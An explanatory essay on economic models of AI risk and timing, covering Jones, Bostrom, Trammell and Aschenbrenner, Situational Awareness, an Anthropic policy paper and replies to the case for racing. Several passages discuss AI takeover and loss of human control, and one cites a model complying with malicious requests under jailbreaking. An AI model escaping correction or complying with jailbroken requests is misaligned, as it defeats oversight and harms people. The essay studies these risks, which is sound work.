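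All of this assumes that people use the time well. As Houlden says, a pause alone is unlikely to make AI safer and would have to come with investment in safety. His model also leaves out a benefit of waiting, which is the chance to find out whether the AI is dangerous before doing something irreversible.

### Rivals and future generations

Markus' Academy (2023), a Princeton lecture series that hosted Jones, summarises both models as the choice of a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who acts for everyone. In reality, Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to decide, who may be unusually willing to gamble or may feel that competition leaves them no choice.

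In a variation on Jones's example, two countries each run an AI that gives its owner 10 percent growth and adds 1 percent a year to the world's extinction risk. The combined risk is 2 percent a year, so $g/\delta$ is 5 and a planner would stop both. But each government compares its own 10 percent growth with only the 1 percent risk that its own AI adds, so its ratio is 10 and it continues. Under Jones's rule, a joint halt can therefore be good for everyone even when neither country has a reason to halt alone.

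Jones's planner counts people who are not yet born but gives their welfare less weight the later they live, so the complaint that it ignores future generations is only partly fair. When Jones lowers the discount rate in the case of infinite growth, giving the future more weight, the acceptable risk at $\gamma = 2$ falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, and it would reach zero with no discounting. If AI also halves mortality, however, the same change raises the acceptable risk to 91 percent, because so many future people would live longer. Much of that figure comes from adding up welfare over a population that grows when fewer people die. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, Jones finds that doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50 percent.

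The planner in Jones's model also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. This assumption troubles many people who would accept the arithmetic. Each person faces the same risk of death in both cases, but only the first could end humanity. Jones accepts that anyone who considers the first case worse should tolerate less risk than his tables allow.

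The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes the other way and counts only people who are alive now. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would extend this to about 1,400 years by reversing ageing. Launching it lengthens the average remaining life if

$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

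where $x$ is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any risk below 97 percent. If the AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent. Economic growth appears nowhere in the calculation.

That 97 percent applies to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. When Bostrom allows safety to improve with time, waiting often becomes worthwhile, though usually for less than ten years. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. If superintelligence would immediately prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would save more existing people than died during it only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Bostrom favours developing the technology quickly until it works, then pausing briefly before using it fully. He leaves the interests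 of future generations to later work, and notes that his earlier research found that very long delays could be worthwhile for their sake if they reduced existential risk.

Barnett thinks most of the worthwhile lives in the future will be those of digital people, and that human extinction, though a terrible tragedy, would not be the end of everything that matters. Jones's model assigns extinction a value of zero. If a surviving AI civilisation were worth half as much as a human one, the loss from extinction would be half as large, and a yearly risk of 2 percent would count as 1 percent. With log utility, that would change Jones's result from "never" to 40 years. Someone who gives no weight to AI successors has no reason to discount the risk this way, however fast the economy might grow.

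Finally, never using AI is perfectly safe in Jones's models, whereas Bostrom expects the existential risk from other technologies to rise. If the world is already dangerous without AI, the case for going ahead is stronger, and some economists argue that faster growth would lower the total risk.

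## The argument that faster growth lowers total risk

Jones asks how much extinction risk society should accept in return for growth. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs the investment firm Situational Awareness, argue that this trade-off often doesn't exist. They think the world is already dangerous and that faster growth shortens the dangerous period. They conclude that even people who care only about humanity's long-run survival should often welcome new technology despite its short-term hazards. The paper develops an argument that Aschenbrenner first published alone in 2020.

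### Crossing a dangerous period faster

Their simplest model contains only state risk. The hazard rate depends on the level of technology $A$ and on nothing else. The chance that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe is

$$S_\infty = e^{-X}, \qquad X = \int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt$$

where $\delta(A_t)$ is the hazard rate at time $t$. The cumulative risk $X$ is the area under the curve of the hazard rate over time. The same area can also be added up over levels of technology:

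$$X = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA$$

where $\dot A$ is the speed at which technology is advancing when it reaches level $A$. If technology passes through every level twice as fast, the area halves.

Suppose the hazard rate climbs from 0.1 percent a year to 0.3 percent and then falls back, averaging 0.2 percent. If the world takes 50 years to get through this period, the cumulative hazard is 0.10 and the chance of catastrophe is 9.5 percent. If it takes 25 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.05 and the chance is 4.9 percent. If the transition to advanced AI adds a one-time risk of 10 percent on either schedule, the total risk falls only from 18.6 to 14.4 percent. If hurrying raised the transition risk above about 14 percent, the faster schedule would be more dangerous.

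In this model, acceleration never raises the total risk, even if it makes the next few years more dangerous. If new technology eventually drives the hazard rate towards zero fast enough, the area under the hazard curve is finite and acceleration reduces it. Otherwise the area is infinite and catastrophe is certain. A temporary acceleration cannot change that, but a permanent one sometimes can, by making the area finite. Permanent stagnation also makes catastrophe certain, because the hazard rate stays above zero for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and enough repetitions would end in disaster.

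The model gives no reason to expect that the hazard rate will ever fall. The paper admits that, based on the model alone, speeding up would rest on a "blind hope".

### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Their second model supplies a reason. Society could consume everything its technology allows, but it chooses to consume only a fraction $x$ and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky production methods or paying for disease monitoring. Consumption and the hazard rate are

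$$C = A\,x, \qquad \delta = \bar\delta\,A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}, \qquad \beta > \alpha > 0,\ \ \beta > 1$$

where $\bar\delta$ sets the overall level of danger. Because $\alpha$ is positive, better technology makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same. Because $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, society can reduce the danger without becoming poorer, by spending all the extra output from new technology on safety. If that were impossible, only ever-falling consumption could prevent a catastrophe.

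A poor society gives up no consumption for safety, because it needs that consumption and its future is worth less than a richer society's, so the hazard rate rises as technology advances. Past a certain level of wealth, society starts to give up some consumption for safety, and the hazard rate falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and they use the same name for pollution that rises and then falls as a country gets richer.

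Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough depends on $\gamma$, the coefficient of risk aversion from Jones's model. Giving up 1 percent of consumption costs an amount of welfare proportional to $C^{1-\gamma}$. With log utility ($\gamma = 1$) that cost is the same however rich people are. With $\gamma = 1.5$ it falls by 29 percent each time consumption doubles, so people keep buying more safety. In the long run the hazard rate then falls each year by

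$$\frac{(\beta-\alpha)(\gamma-1)}{\beta+\gamma-1}\;g$$

where $g$ is the growth rate of technology. Humanity has a chance of surviving only if $\gamma$ is above 1. With log utility the hazard rate falls in proportion to $1/t$, and the area under such a curve is infinite. A high $\gamma$, which made Jones's planner switch the AI off early, is therefore what makes long-term survival possible here.

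Trammell and Aschenbrenner run a simulation with $\gamma$ at 1.5, growth at 2 percent and today's hazard rate at 0.1 percent a year. In it, the hazard rate peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity's chance of survival is about 65 percent. Jumping the world ten years ahead today would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

After the hazard rate peaks, it falls by only about 0.4 percent a year, so it takes roughly 170 years to halve. More than 90 percent of the cumulative risk comes after the peak. In a forum discussion of the 2020 version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader asked why the graphs covered hundreds of years when people who worry about AI usually think in terms of 20 to 100. The question matters because most of the danger that faster growth avoids in this model lies in a future nobody knows much about.

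The model also assumes that governments choose the best safety policy. The paper cites one estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly a millionth of its output, but calls this a large underestimate because it leaves out the cost of regulation. The paper accepts that bad policy could weaken or reverse its result. It also says it is no argument against regulating risky technologies, since strict regulation is one of the things growth is supposed to bring sooner. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same family of models. It argues that if richer societies will put safety ahead of growth, safety deserves more weight now than speeding up the economy, other things equal.

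### Danger from the step to advanced AI

Many people who worry about AI think its danger is mainly transition risk. Jones once compared new technologies to Russian roulette, where each invention is another pull of the trigger. On that picture, pulling the trigger faster changes only the date of a disaster, and the safest course is to stop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this and extend their formula to cover it:

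$$\delta = \bar\delta\,A^{\alpha}\,\dot A^{\,\zeta}\,x^{\beta}$$

The exponent $\zeta$ measures how strongly yearly risk responds to the speed of progress. If $\zeta$ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk and halves the number of years, so total risk stays the same. If $\zeta$ is 2, the yearly risk quadruples and the total doubles.

Their answer to the objection relies on policy. Faster progress makes each year more dangerous, so a given sacrifice prevents more harm and society makes larger sacrifices. Once society has begun to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as

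$$\zeta < 1 + \frac{\beta}{\gamma - 1}$$

which is 5 with the values in their simulation. Before society has begun, the limit is still 1. The higher limit assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works like this, but protective equipment does not, because every laboratory needs its own. The authors say their formula exaggerates the effect, and that other plausible models would probably not produce it. AI safety seems to include both kinds of work. A method for detecting deception might carry over to many systems, while each new system still needs its own tests.

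In a revision with the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". However, according to a passage from the revision quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, the safest growth rate may be finite if danger rises more than proportionally with the speed of experimentation, though it is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

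An example shows how much room that leaves. Suppose state risk is 0.1 percent a year, transition risk at today's speed is 0.01 percent a year, $\zeta$ is 2 and policy does not respond. If progress runs at $m$ times today's speed, the risk from what is now one year's progress is

$$\frac{0.1}{m} + 0.01\,m \ \text{ percent}$$

The risk is lowest at about three times today's growth rate. At fifteen times today's rate, or roughly 30 percent growth instead of 2 percent, the risk is 0.157 percent, compared with 0.11 percent today. So the safest growth rate can be well above today's and still far below explosive growth. 2PM says slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions", which goes well beyond the paper's claims about transition risk.

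According to a summary of *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad earlier objected that consumption drives the danger in Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, whereas the growth of technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks. The newer models largely answer this objection because technology raises the hazard rate directly in them. Thorstad also doubted whether wealth would reduce those risks, and this doubt is harder to answer because it depends on what governments would do.

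### What the growth forecast changes

The next table, derived from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's numbers, shows how large a one-time existential risk from AI would have to be to offset the reduction in state risk from faster growth. It uses the simulated world in which technology grows 2 percent a year and humanity has a 65 percent chance of survival.

| Effect of AI on growth | One-time risk that cancels the benefit |
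|---|---|
| 0.66 percent more output after ten years | 0.04% |
| An immediate ten-year leap | 1.1% |
| Permanent growth of 30 percent a year | 33% |

If Acemoglu is right, AI brings the wealth that pays for safety about four months sooner. That avoids so little state risk that AI itself would have to be extremely safe to lower total risk. If growth is explosive, cumulative risk falls from 0.43 to about 0.03, and that reduction can outweigh a very large danger from AI.

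The 33 percent figure is a strong argument against permanent stagnation, because it compares explosive growth with never having it. A short pause adds much less risk, since the same growth follows afterwards. If technology stands still for one year, the world spends an extra year at today's hazard rate, which adds 0.1 percentage points of risk whichever growth forecast is right. By Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own figures, a one-year pause therefore improves humanity's chances if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

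*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the same two dangers, the risk of launching an advanced AI and the background risk that builds up during a delay. Waiting makes sense as long as launch risk falls faster than background risk accumulates. Binder was surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few percent could still be rational to accept. Waiting would also become more dangerous if existing AI increased background risk. If AI systems that help people design biological weapons raised that risk to 1 percent a year, a one-year pause would have to lower launch risk by about one percentage point to be worthwhile.

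Explosive growth also makes it harder for safety to keep up. In the simulation, society starts giving up consumption for safety about 25 years from now, and 50 years later it gives up nearly half of what it could consume. At fifteen times the speed, it would start in less than two years and reach nearly half about three years after that. Laws, safety research and public opinion would all have to change fifteen times as fast.

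Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that faster growth can raise total risk if safety does not speed up along with technology. In their example, the hazard rate is $A_t/(1+t)^2$, where $A_t$ is the level of technology, so technology adds danger and safety improves only with time. Cumulative risk is finite if technology grows like $(1+t)^{0.5}$, and humanity may survive, but it is infinite if technology grows like $(1+t)^{1.5}$, and humanity cannot survive. AI could speed up some safety work, such as searching code for flaws, but treaties and legislation depend on people reaching agreement.

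The wealth might also come too late. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), all the danger falls within the AI takeoff, the period of rapid progress towards the most advanced systems. As the takeoff proceeds, less danger remains to be prevented, and an extra unit of AI services is worth the same at every date, so growing wealth does not strengthen the case for safety. Growiec and Prettner go further by assuming that people lose the power to correct the AI once it takes over. If so, people need to pay for safety before explosive growth makes them rich.

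### Deaths during a delay

Bostrom's 2026 case for speed starts from the people who will die of ageing and disease if superintelligence is delayed, and it does not depend on growth reducing existential risk. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. Waiting may make the operation safer, but the disease may kill the patient first.

In his basic timing model, people die at a rate $m_0$ a year before superintelligence and at a much lower rate $m_1$ afterwards. The risk $p$ that launching it kills everyone starts at $p_0$ and falls at a rate $r$ as safety research advances. To maximise the expected remaining years of people alive today, society should launch at

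$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or immediately if this is negative. An equivalent rule is to wait until the risk has fallen to

$$p = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

The numerator is the yearly mortality that superintelligence would prevent, so the more lives it would save each year, the more risk is worth accepting.

Bostrom sets $m_0$ at 1/40 and $m_1$ at 1/1,400. If safety research cuts the risk by 10 percent each year, society should launch once the risk is down to about 19 percent. That means waiting eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent and more than nine years if it starts at 50 percent. If research halves the risk each year, waiting adds much more safety, and the launch threshold falls to 3.4 percent. If research cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year, the threshold rises to 69 percent, because people would die faster than the technology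 became safer.

These thresholds are too high for short delays. A constant death rate of 1/40 gives an average of 40 more years of life, but it also implies that 2.5 percent of people die every year. The actual figure is about 0.75 percent, because most deaths come in old age. At that rate, the 19 percent threshold falls to about 6 percent, and a world that starts at 20 percent waits about a decade instead of eight months.

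Other assumptions can make the best launch date later or earlier. Bostrom finds that discounting future years by 3 percent lengthens the eight-month wait to 2.6 years, while assuming that life after superintelligence is twice as good eliminates it. People who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

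Bostrom's preference for a short pause just before full use comes from a version of his model in which safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, 25 percent for the next year and 5 percent for five years after that. The best pause is about four months if the starting risk is 5 percent and 1.3 years if it is 20 percent. These lengths depend closely on the rates of decline, which he assumed.

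He also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later warnings, move research to less careful countries, or let computing power pile up so that progress jumps when the pause ends. For such reasons, he says the models alone do not support any particular policy. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nonetheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

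### What changed since *Astronomical Waste*

Twenty-three years earlier, Bostrom had put safety far ahead of speed. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimated that every second of delay in settling the galaxies around our own loses at least ten trillion possible human lives. However, galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses only a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, and Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

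Bostrom's 2026 estimate counts only people alive today and assumes that superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths. On those assumptions, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 16 months, because many people would die while they waited. His 2003 figure is larger because it includes everyone who might ever live, and a delay of a few years hardly affects their number.

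Bostrom's 2003 paper already said that someone who cares mainly about existing people must balance the danger of a catastrophe against the danger of dying of old age first, and his 2026 paper works out that balance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner share the 2003 paper's main aim, humanity's long-term survival, and favour speed only because they think it makes survival more likely.

### Medical gains under each forecast

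The argument that speed would save lives depends more on medicine than on GDP. The table below applies Bostrom's formula to three medical outcomes, using his death rate of 2.5 percent and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year.

| Average years left after launch | Launch threshold | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Wait if risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 18.6% | none | 8 months |
| 60 | 6.4% | none | 11 years |
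| 41 | 0.5% | 22 years | 36 years |

If AI adds only a year to the average life, there is little reason to hurry. The medical gains could be larger even if GDP grows slowly, since a cheap drug could save many lives while adding little to measured output. But some reasons for expecting low growth apply to medicine too. If AI does little to speed up research, or hospitals are slow to adopt its discoveries, cures will also come slowly. Bostrom himself expects AI systems just short of superintelligence to have little immediate effect on death rates, because new treatments need long clinical trials.

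If those weaker systems did produce effective treatments for ageing, the case for waiting would be stronger. In the scenario with the early burst of safety progress and a starting risk of 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years at today's death rate. It would be 6.3 years if mortality had already fallen to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence. A pause that allowed medical research with existing AI to continue would therefore lead to fewer deaths than one that stopped it.

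Explosive growth makes large medical gains more plausible, but its effect on the best launch date depends on whether safety research speeds up too. If AI helps researchers cut the risk by 90 percent a year, a world that starts at 20 percent should wait 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 1 percent. If safety research falls behind and cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year, the best choice under Bostrom's formula is to launch at once. The reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* implies that such a world should keep waiting, for centuries if necessary.

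## Aschenbrenner's case for racing and the replies to it

Jones and Bostrom ask how much danger the world should accept in exchange for AI's benefits. Governments also care which country gets the technology first. The best-known argument that the United States must be first is Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and also wrote on growth and existential risk with Trammell. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called the series a useful synthesis of conversations in Silicon Valley, but warned that much of it was speculation.

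### The argument in six premises

Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States has to reach superintelligence before China, with a lead of about two years if possible. His argument has six premises, which depend on economic growth to different degrees.

1. AI systems will soon do the work of AI researchers. This requires the automation of one occupation, whatever happens to GDP.
2. Automated researchers will make ten years of progress in about one year, which leads to superintelligence. This requires explosive progress within AI research, a very small part of the economy.
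3. Superintelligence will solve robotics, and robots will build more robots and factories. Growth could then reach 30 percent a year or more. This is a forecast of explosive growth.
4. Military technology will advance by a century in less than a decade. New kinds of weapons require only fast military research, while weapons in overwhelming numbers also require explosive growth.
5. A lead of one to three years, or perhaps only months, will therefore become a decisive strategic advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons. This requires explosive growth only if the leader has to win by outproducing its rival.
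6. China can catch up, and a dictatorship with such an advantage could make its rule permanent. This requires no growth forecast.

Slow growth in the national accounts is therefore weak evidence against the argument. AI companies could automate their own research while the rest of the economy grew at 2 or 3 percent. Aschenbrenner accepts the bottleneck argument for the economy as a whole, and thinks people may still be getting ordinary haircuts when superintelligence arrives. Someone who expects low growth can reject the prediction of robot factories and still believe there is a race for a weapon.

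### From automated research to new weapons

In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates how many automated researchers there could be. He expected the industry to have tens of millions of high-end chips by 2027, each costing about a dollar an hour. At 2024 prices, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens (word fragments), so the chips could produce about a trillion tokens an hour. He assumes that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. The chips would then match nearly 200 million people, or about 100 million if half the chips ran experiments instead.

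When Aschenbrenner wrote, a leading AI company had a few hundred researchers. He assumes that a million times as many would use their limited chips ten times as effectively, and so make ten years of progress in one year. He does not expect progress to be a million times faster, because the researchers would still have to share those chips for their experiments.

Aschenbrenner credits his friend James Bradbury with the best objection. Tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning, yet they contribute little to the most advanced models, apparently because they lack computing power. If so, adding researchers without adding chips would not help much. Aschenbrenner replies that few academics work on the relevant problems and that they do not know what the companies have learned privately. Both points are plausible, but the factor of ten remains a guess.

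He also considers whether ideas get harder to find. By his estimate, algorithms became about 100 times more efficient every four years while research staff grew at most tenfold. If that pattern holds, a 100-fold gain supplies 100 times as many automated researchers, and the next 100-fold gain requires only ten times as many. Progress then accelerates, much as output does in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. But the computing power companies had for experiments also grew greatly over each four-year period. Some of the progress he attributes to researchers probably came from this extra computing power, so the returns to research effort are likely lower than he estimates.

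In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner bases the step from research to weapons on a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War. A US-led coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a 20- to 30-year lead in military technology. If superintelligence made military technology advance ten times as fast as usual, a lead of two to three years would be worth about as much. For a six-month lead to be worth that much, the technology would have to advance 40 to 60 times as fast, so his claim that months might be decisive needs a much stronger assumption.

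Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome even a nuclear deterrent, with sensors that find submarines, tiny drones that sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Of these methods, only the mass-produced interceptors depend on explosive growth.

The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He argues that a country planning to destroy every enemy warhead at once could never rehearse the attack under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or deliver warheads in other ways. Fearon concludes that even a country with huge economic and conventional military advantages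 could not safely invade a nuclear rival. This is a serious problem for the argument, because a single surviving missile could destroy a city. The early Cold War is also a counterexample, since the United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and still could not impose its will on the Soviet Union. Aschenbrenner could answer that the early arsenal was small and that automated factories would produce weapons much faster, but that answer depends on explosive growth.

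### Anthropic's version of the argument

The AI company Anthropic made a related case in its policy paper *2028* (May 2026). It estimated that US models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and argued that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In its preferred scenario, China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up for the gap by adopting AI faster.

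Anthropic proposes to create the lead mainly by holding China back. Its main tools would be tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against distillation attacks, in which a company trains its model on outputs harvested from a rival's model. According to an analysis Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it would also gain commercially from these measures.

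The paper's military argument does not depend on explosive growth, since an AI skill such as hacking could be dangerous even if GDP hardly changed. Anthropic says a government could deploy a new AI capability, such as control of drone swarms, within weeks. Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, China's government could have used it against American infrastructure.

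Unlike Aschenbrenner, Anthropic describes a competition with no end point. It considers having the most capable models most important but accepts that faster adoption could more than make up for weaker models. That possibility matters more to people who think AI will spread slowly. Anthropic also expects a lead to help safety, because under pressure from a close rival, companies might skip tests and governments might put off regulation. To show that Chinese companies are less careful, it cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for US models.

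### What a lead is worth in output

A follower loses ground in the same way as an economy that delays AI. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and the leader grows at 30 percent a year while the follower stays at 2.5 percent until it has the same AI. After a lead of $n$ years, the leader's economy is larger by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1.30}{1.025}\right)^{n}$$

The table shows the leader's output as a multiple of the follower's. A one-year lead makes the leader's output 27 percent larger, and a two-year lead makes it 61 percent larger. The ratio then stays the same. For the low-growth view, the table uses Acemoglu's productivity estimate, spread evenly over ten years.

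| Lead | Low-growth view | Growth of 30% a year | Output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.0003 | 1.13 | 1.4 |
| 1 year | 1.0007 | 1.27 | 1.95 |
| 2 years | 1.0013 | 1.61 | 3.8 |
| 10 years | 1.007 | 10.8 | 800 |

At 30 percent annual growth, a lead of 12 to 24 months is valuable but is not enough by itself for one country to dominate another. Aschenbrenner writes that countries with the lead would far outgrow those behind within at most a decade. At 30 percent, that would happen only if the others kept growing at 2.5 percent for the whole decade, which amounts to a ten-year lead. For a two-year lead to make one economy ten times as large as the other, the leader's output would have to more than triple every year.

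The advantage is even smaller when measured against the whole world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it grew at 30 percent a year and the rest of the world at 2.5 percent, its share would reach 30 percent after one year and 35 percent after two. It would take about four and a half years to produce more than half of world output.

### Accelerating growth and the exclusion of the follower

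Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines what would turn a modest lead into dominance. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, considers a decisive strategic advantage that a country achieves just by growing, without attacking anybody. The simplest route is accelerating growth, which Forethought models as

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

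where $Y_0$ is output at the start and $k$ is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is $kY$, so a larger economy grows faster.

Suppose the leader is 27 percent larger when both countries enter this kind of growth, and the follower starts out growing 30 percent a year. The leader then starts at 38 percent. It is 44 percent larger after one year, about twice as large after two, and more than six times as large after two and a half. If both had grown at the same constant rate, the leader would have stayed 27 percent larger.

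This result assumes that the two countries do not interact. If the follower trades with the rest of the world, their combined size determines how fast they grow. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. It thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the US share to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

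The leader would also have to give up some trade. No country can make advanced chips alone, so a sudden break in trade could greatly reduce output everywhere. Forethought thinks a leader might accept that loss if its economy could recover within months, or might separate from its rivals gradually. Its willingness to accept the loss depends on explosive growth, since a country growing at 2.5 percent a year would need decades to make it up.

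Forethought considers the diffusion of technology the strongest objection. A follower can hire experts, steal research, take machines apart or train its own models on the outputs of the leader's. Trade makes this hard to prevent. AI can supply designs and instructions, but most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would therefore compete to sell their services to, say, a German manufacturer, which would build the new robots in Germany. To keep the country's lead, the US government would have to block sales that would make Americans richer. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* observes that one country's advances in AI already usually reach the other quickly, through ordinary diffusion or theft.

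A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects diffusion to slow once AI systems do the research, because no human employee would know the important secrets and the leader's AI systems would be better at stopping cyberattacks. The commenter thinks a head start of years would be enough even for a small nation, and one of months might be, as long as nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. These safeguards might protect research results, but customers could still learn how a robot works by taking it apart.

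Forethought tentatively thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks a US-led bloc that extends today's chip controls is the most likely case. Anthropic's proposals move in that direction, although Anthropic also wants to sell American AI worldwide, which would spread some of the gains. The leader could make a temporary lead permanent by using it to claim resources in space, where far more energy is available because less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches Earth.

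A lead of months could bring economic dominance only if growth were extraordinarily fast. In Forethought's example, a company with $1 trillion of factories and machines tries to overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. To do so in nine months, it would have to double its physical capital every month. Forethought first estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AI could do all human work, though it later considered faster doubling more plausible.

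### How a decisive prize makes the race more dangerous

The most direct reply to Aschenbrenner accepts his view of what superintelligence could do. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. They argue that a race would then be self-defeating, because the leader would have to avoid a war, keep control of the AI, and remain a democracy afterwards.

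A race risks war because China would have a strong reason to stop an American project that it believed would soon make its nuclear weapons useless, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. Better security could keep China from stealing the research and erasing the American lead, but it would also make an attack more attractive. China might hold back if it did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It might also hold back if it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

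Aschenbrenner largely accepts this danger. He predicts very strong incentives for a first strike, and he wants to offer China a deal once an American victory is certain so that it doesn't launch a last desperate attack. If Katzke and Futerman are right, the offer would probably come too late, because a government facing certain defeat has the most reason to attack. The deal would also require China to trust a country that was about to gain complete military superiority.

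Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike make such a war less rational but do not rule it out. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A government might attack because it feared for its nuclear weapons, even if they were safe.

In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues for a faster and more transparent race. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before advanced AI arrives, when governments do not know what their rivals can do, and that such a race could shorten this period and make the risks clearer to everyone. Miles Brundage replies in the collection that competition already makes companies cut corners on safety. Kreps's case is weakest on transparency, since a country trying to protect its lead has good reasons to keep its work secret.

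Controlling AI is also harder under the assumptions that favour racing. A lead of months can be decisive only if capabilities rise very quickly, which would leave little time to check whether safety methods still work on each new system. A system able to defeat the world's armies would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects AI to give the winner a decisive advantage should worry more about losing control of it than someone who expects gradual progress, though they do not estimate how likely loss of control is.

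Even a superintelligence that people control could be used to destroy the democracy that built it. Whoever gave it orders, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China. A coup normally needs many people who are willing to obey, and AI systems could replace them. Aschenbrenner makes this argument about dictators and also writes that whoever controls superintelligence could probably overthrow the US government. He places his hope in the American constitutional tradition, but courts and elected representatives would have little chance to supervise a secret, rushed project.

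### The private benefit of winning

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also argue from national self-interest, but they doubt that winning would bring as large an advantage as racers think. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that matches the most competent people in every cognitive field. They question whether reaching a certain level of AI would give a country power over everyone with a slightly weaker system. If capability rises through many small steps, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, so the winner of a close race would gain little.

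A large lead would be hard to keep. Experts generally rated AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 means a company can withstand a top-priority operation by a powerful state. A thief who copied a finished model could erase much of a lead at once. A rival could also train on the leader's outputs or sabotage its data centres. Aschenbrenner agrees that poor security could lose the United States its lead, so he wants to lock down the laboratories. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that quick fixes would not achieve the highest security levels within months, though they accept that AI might help strengthen defences.

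The strongest argument for expecting a large lead is that automated research could pull one country far ahead before others react. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a country has a decisive strategic advantage only if its people stay in control of the AI. Faster progress makes it more likely that no one will control it.

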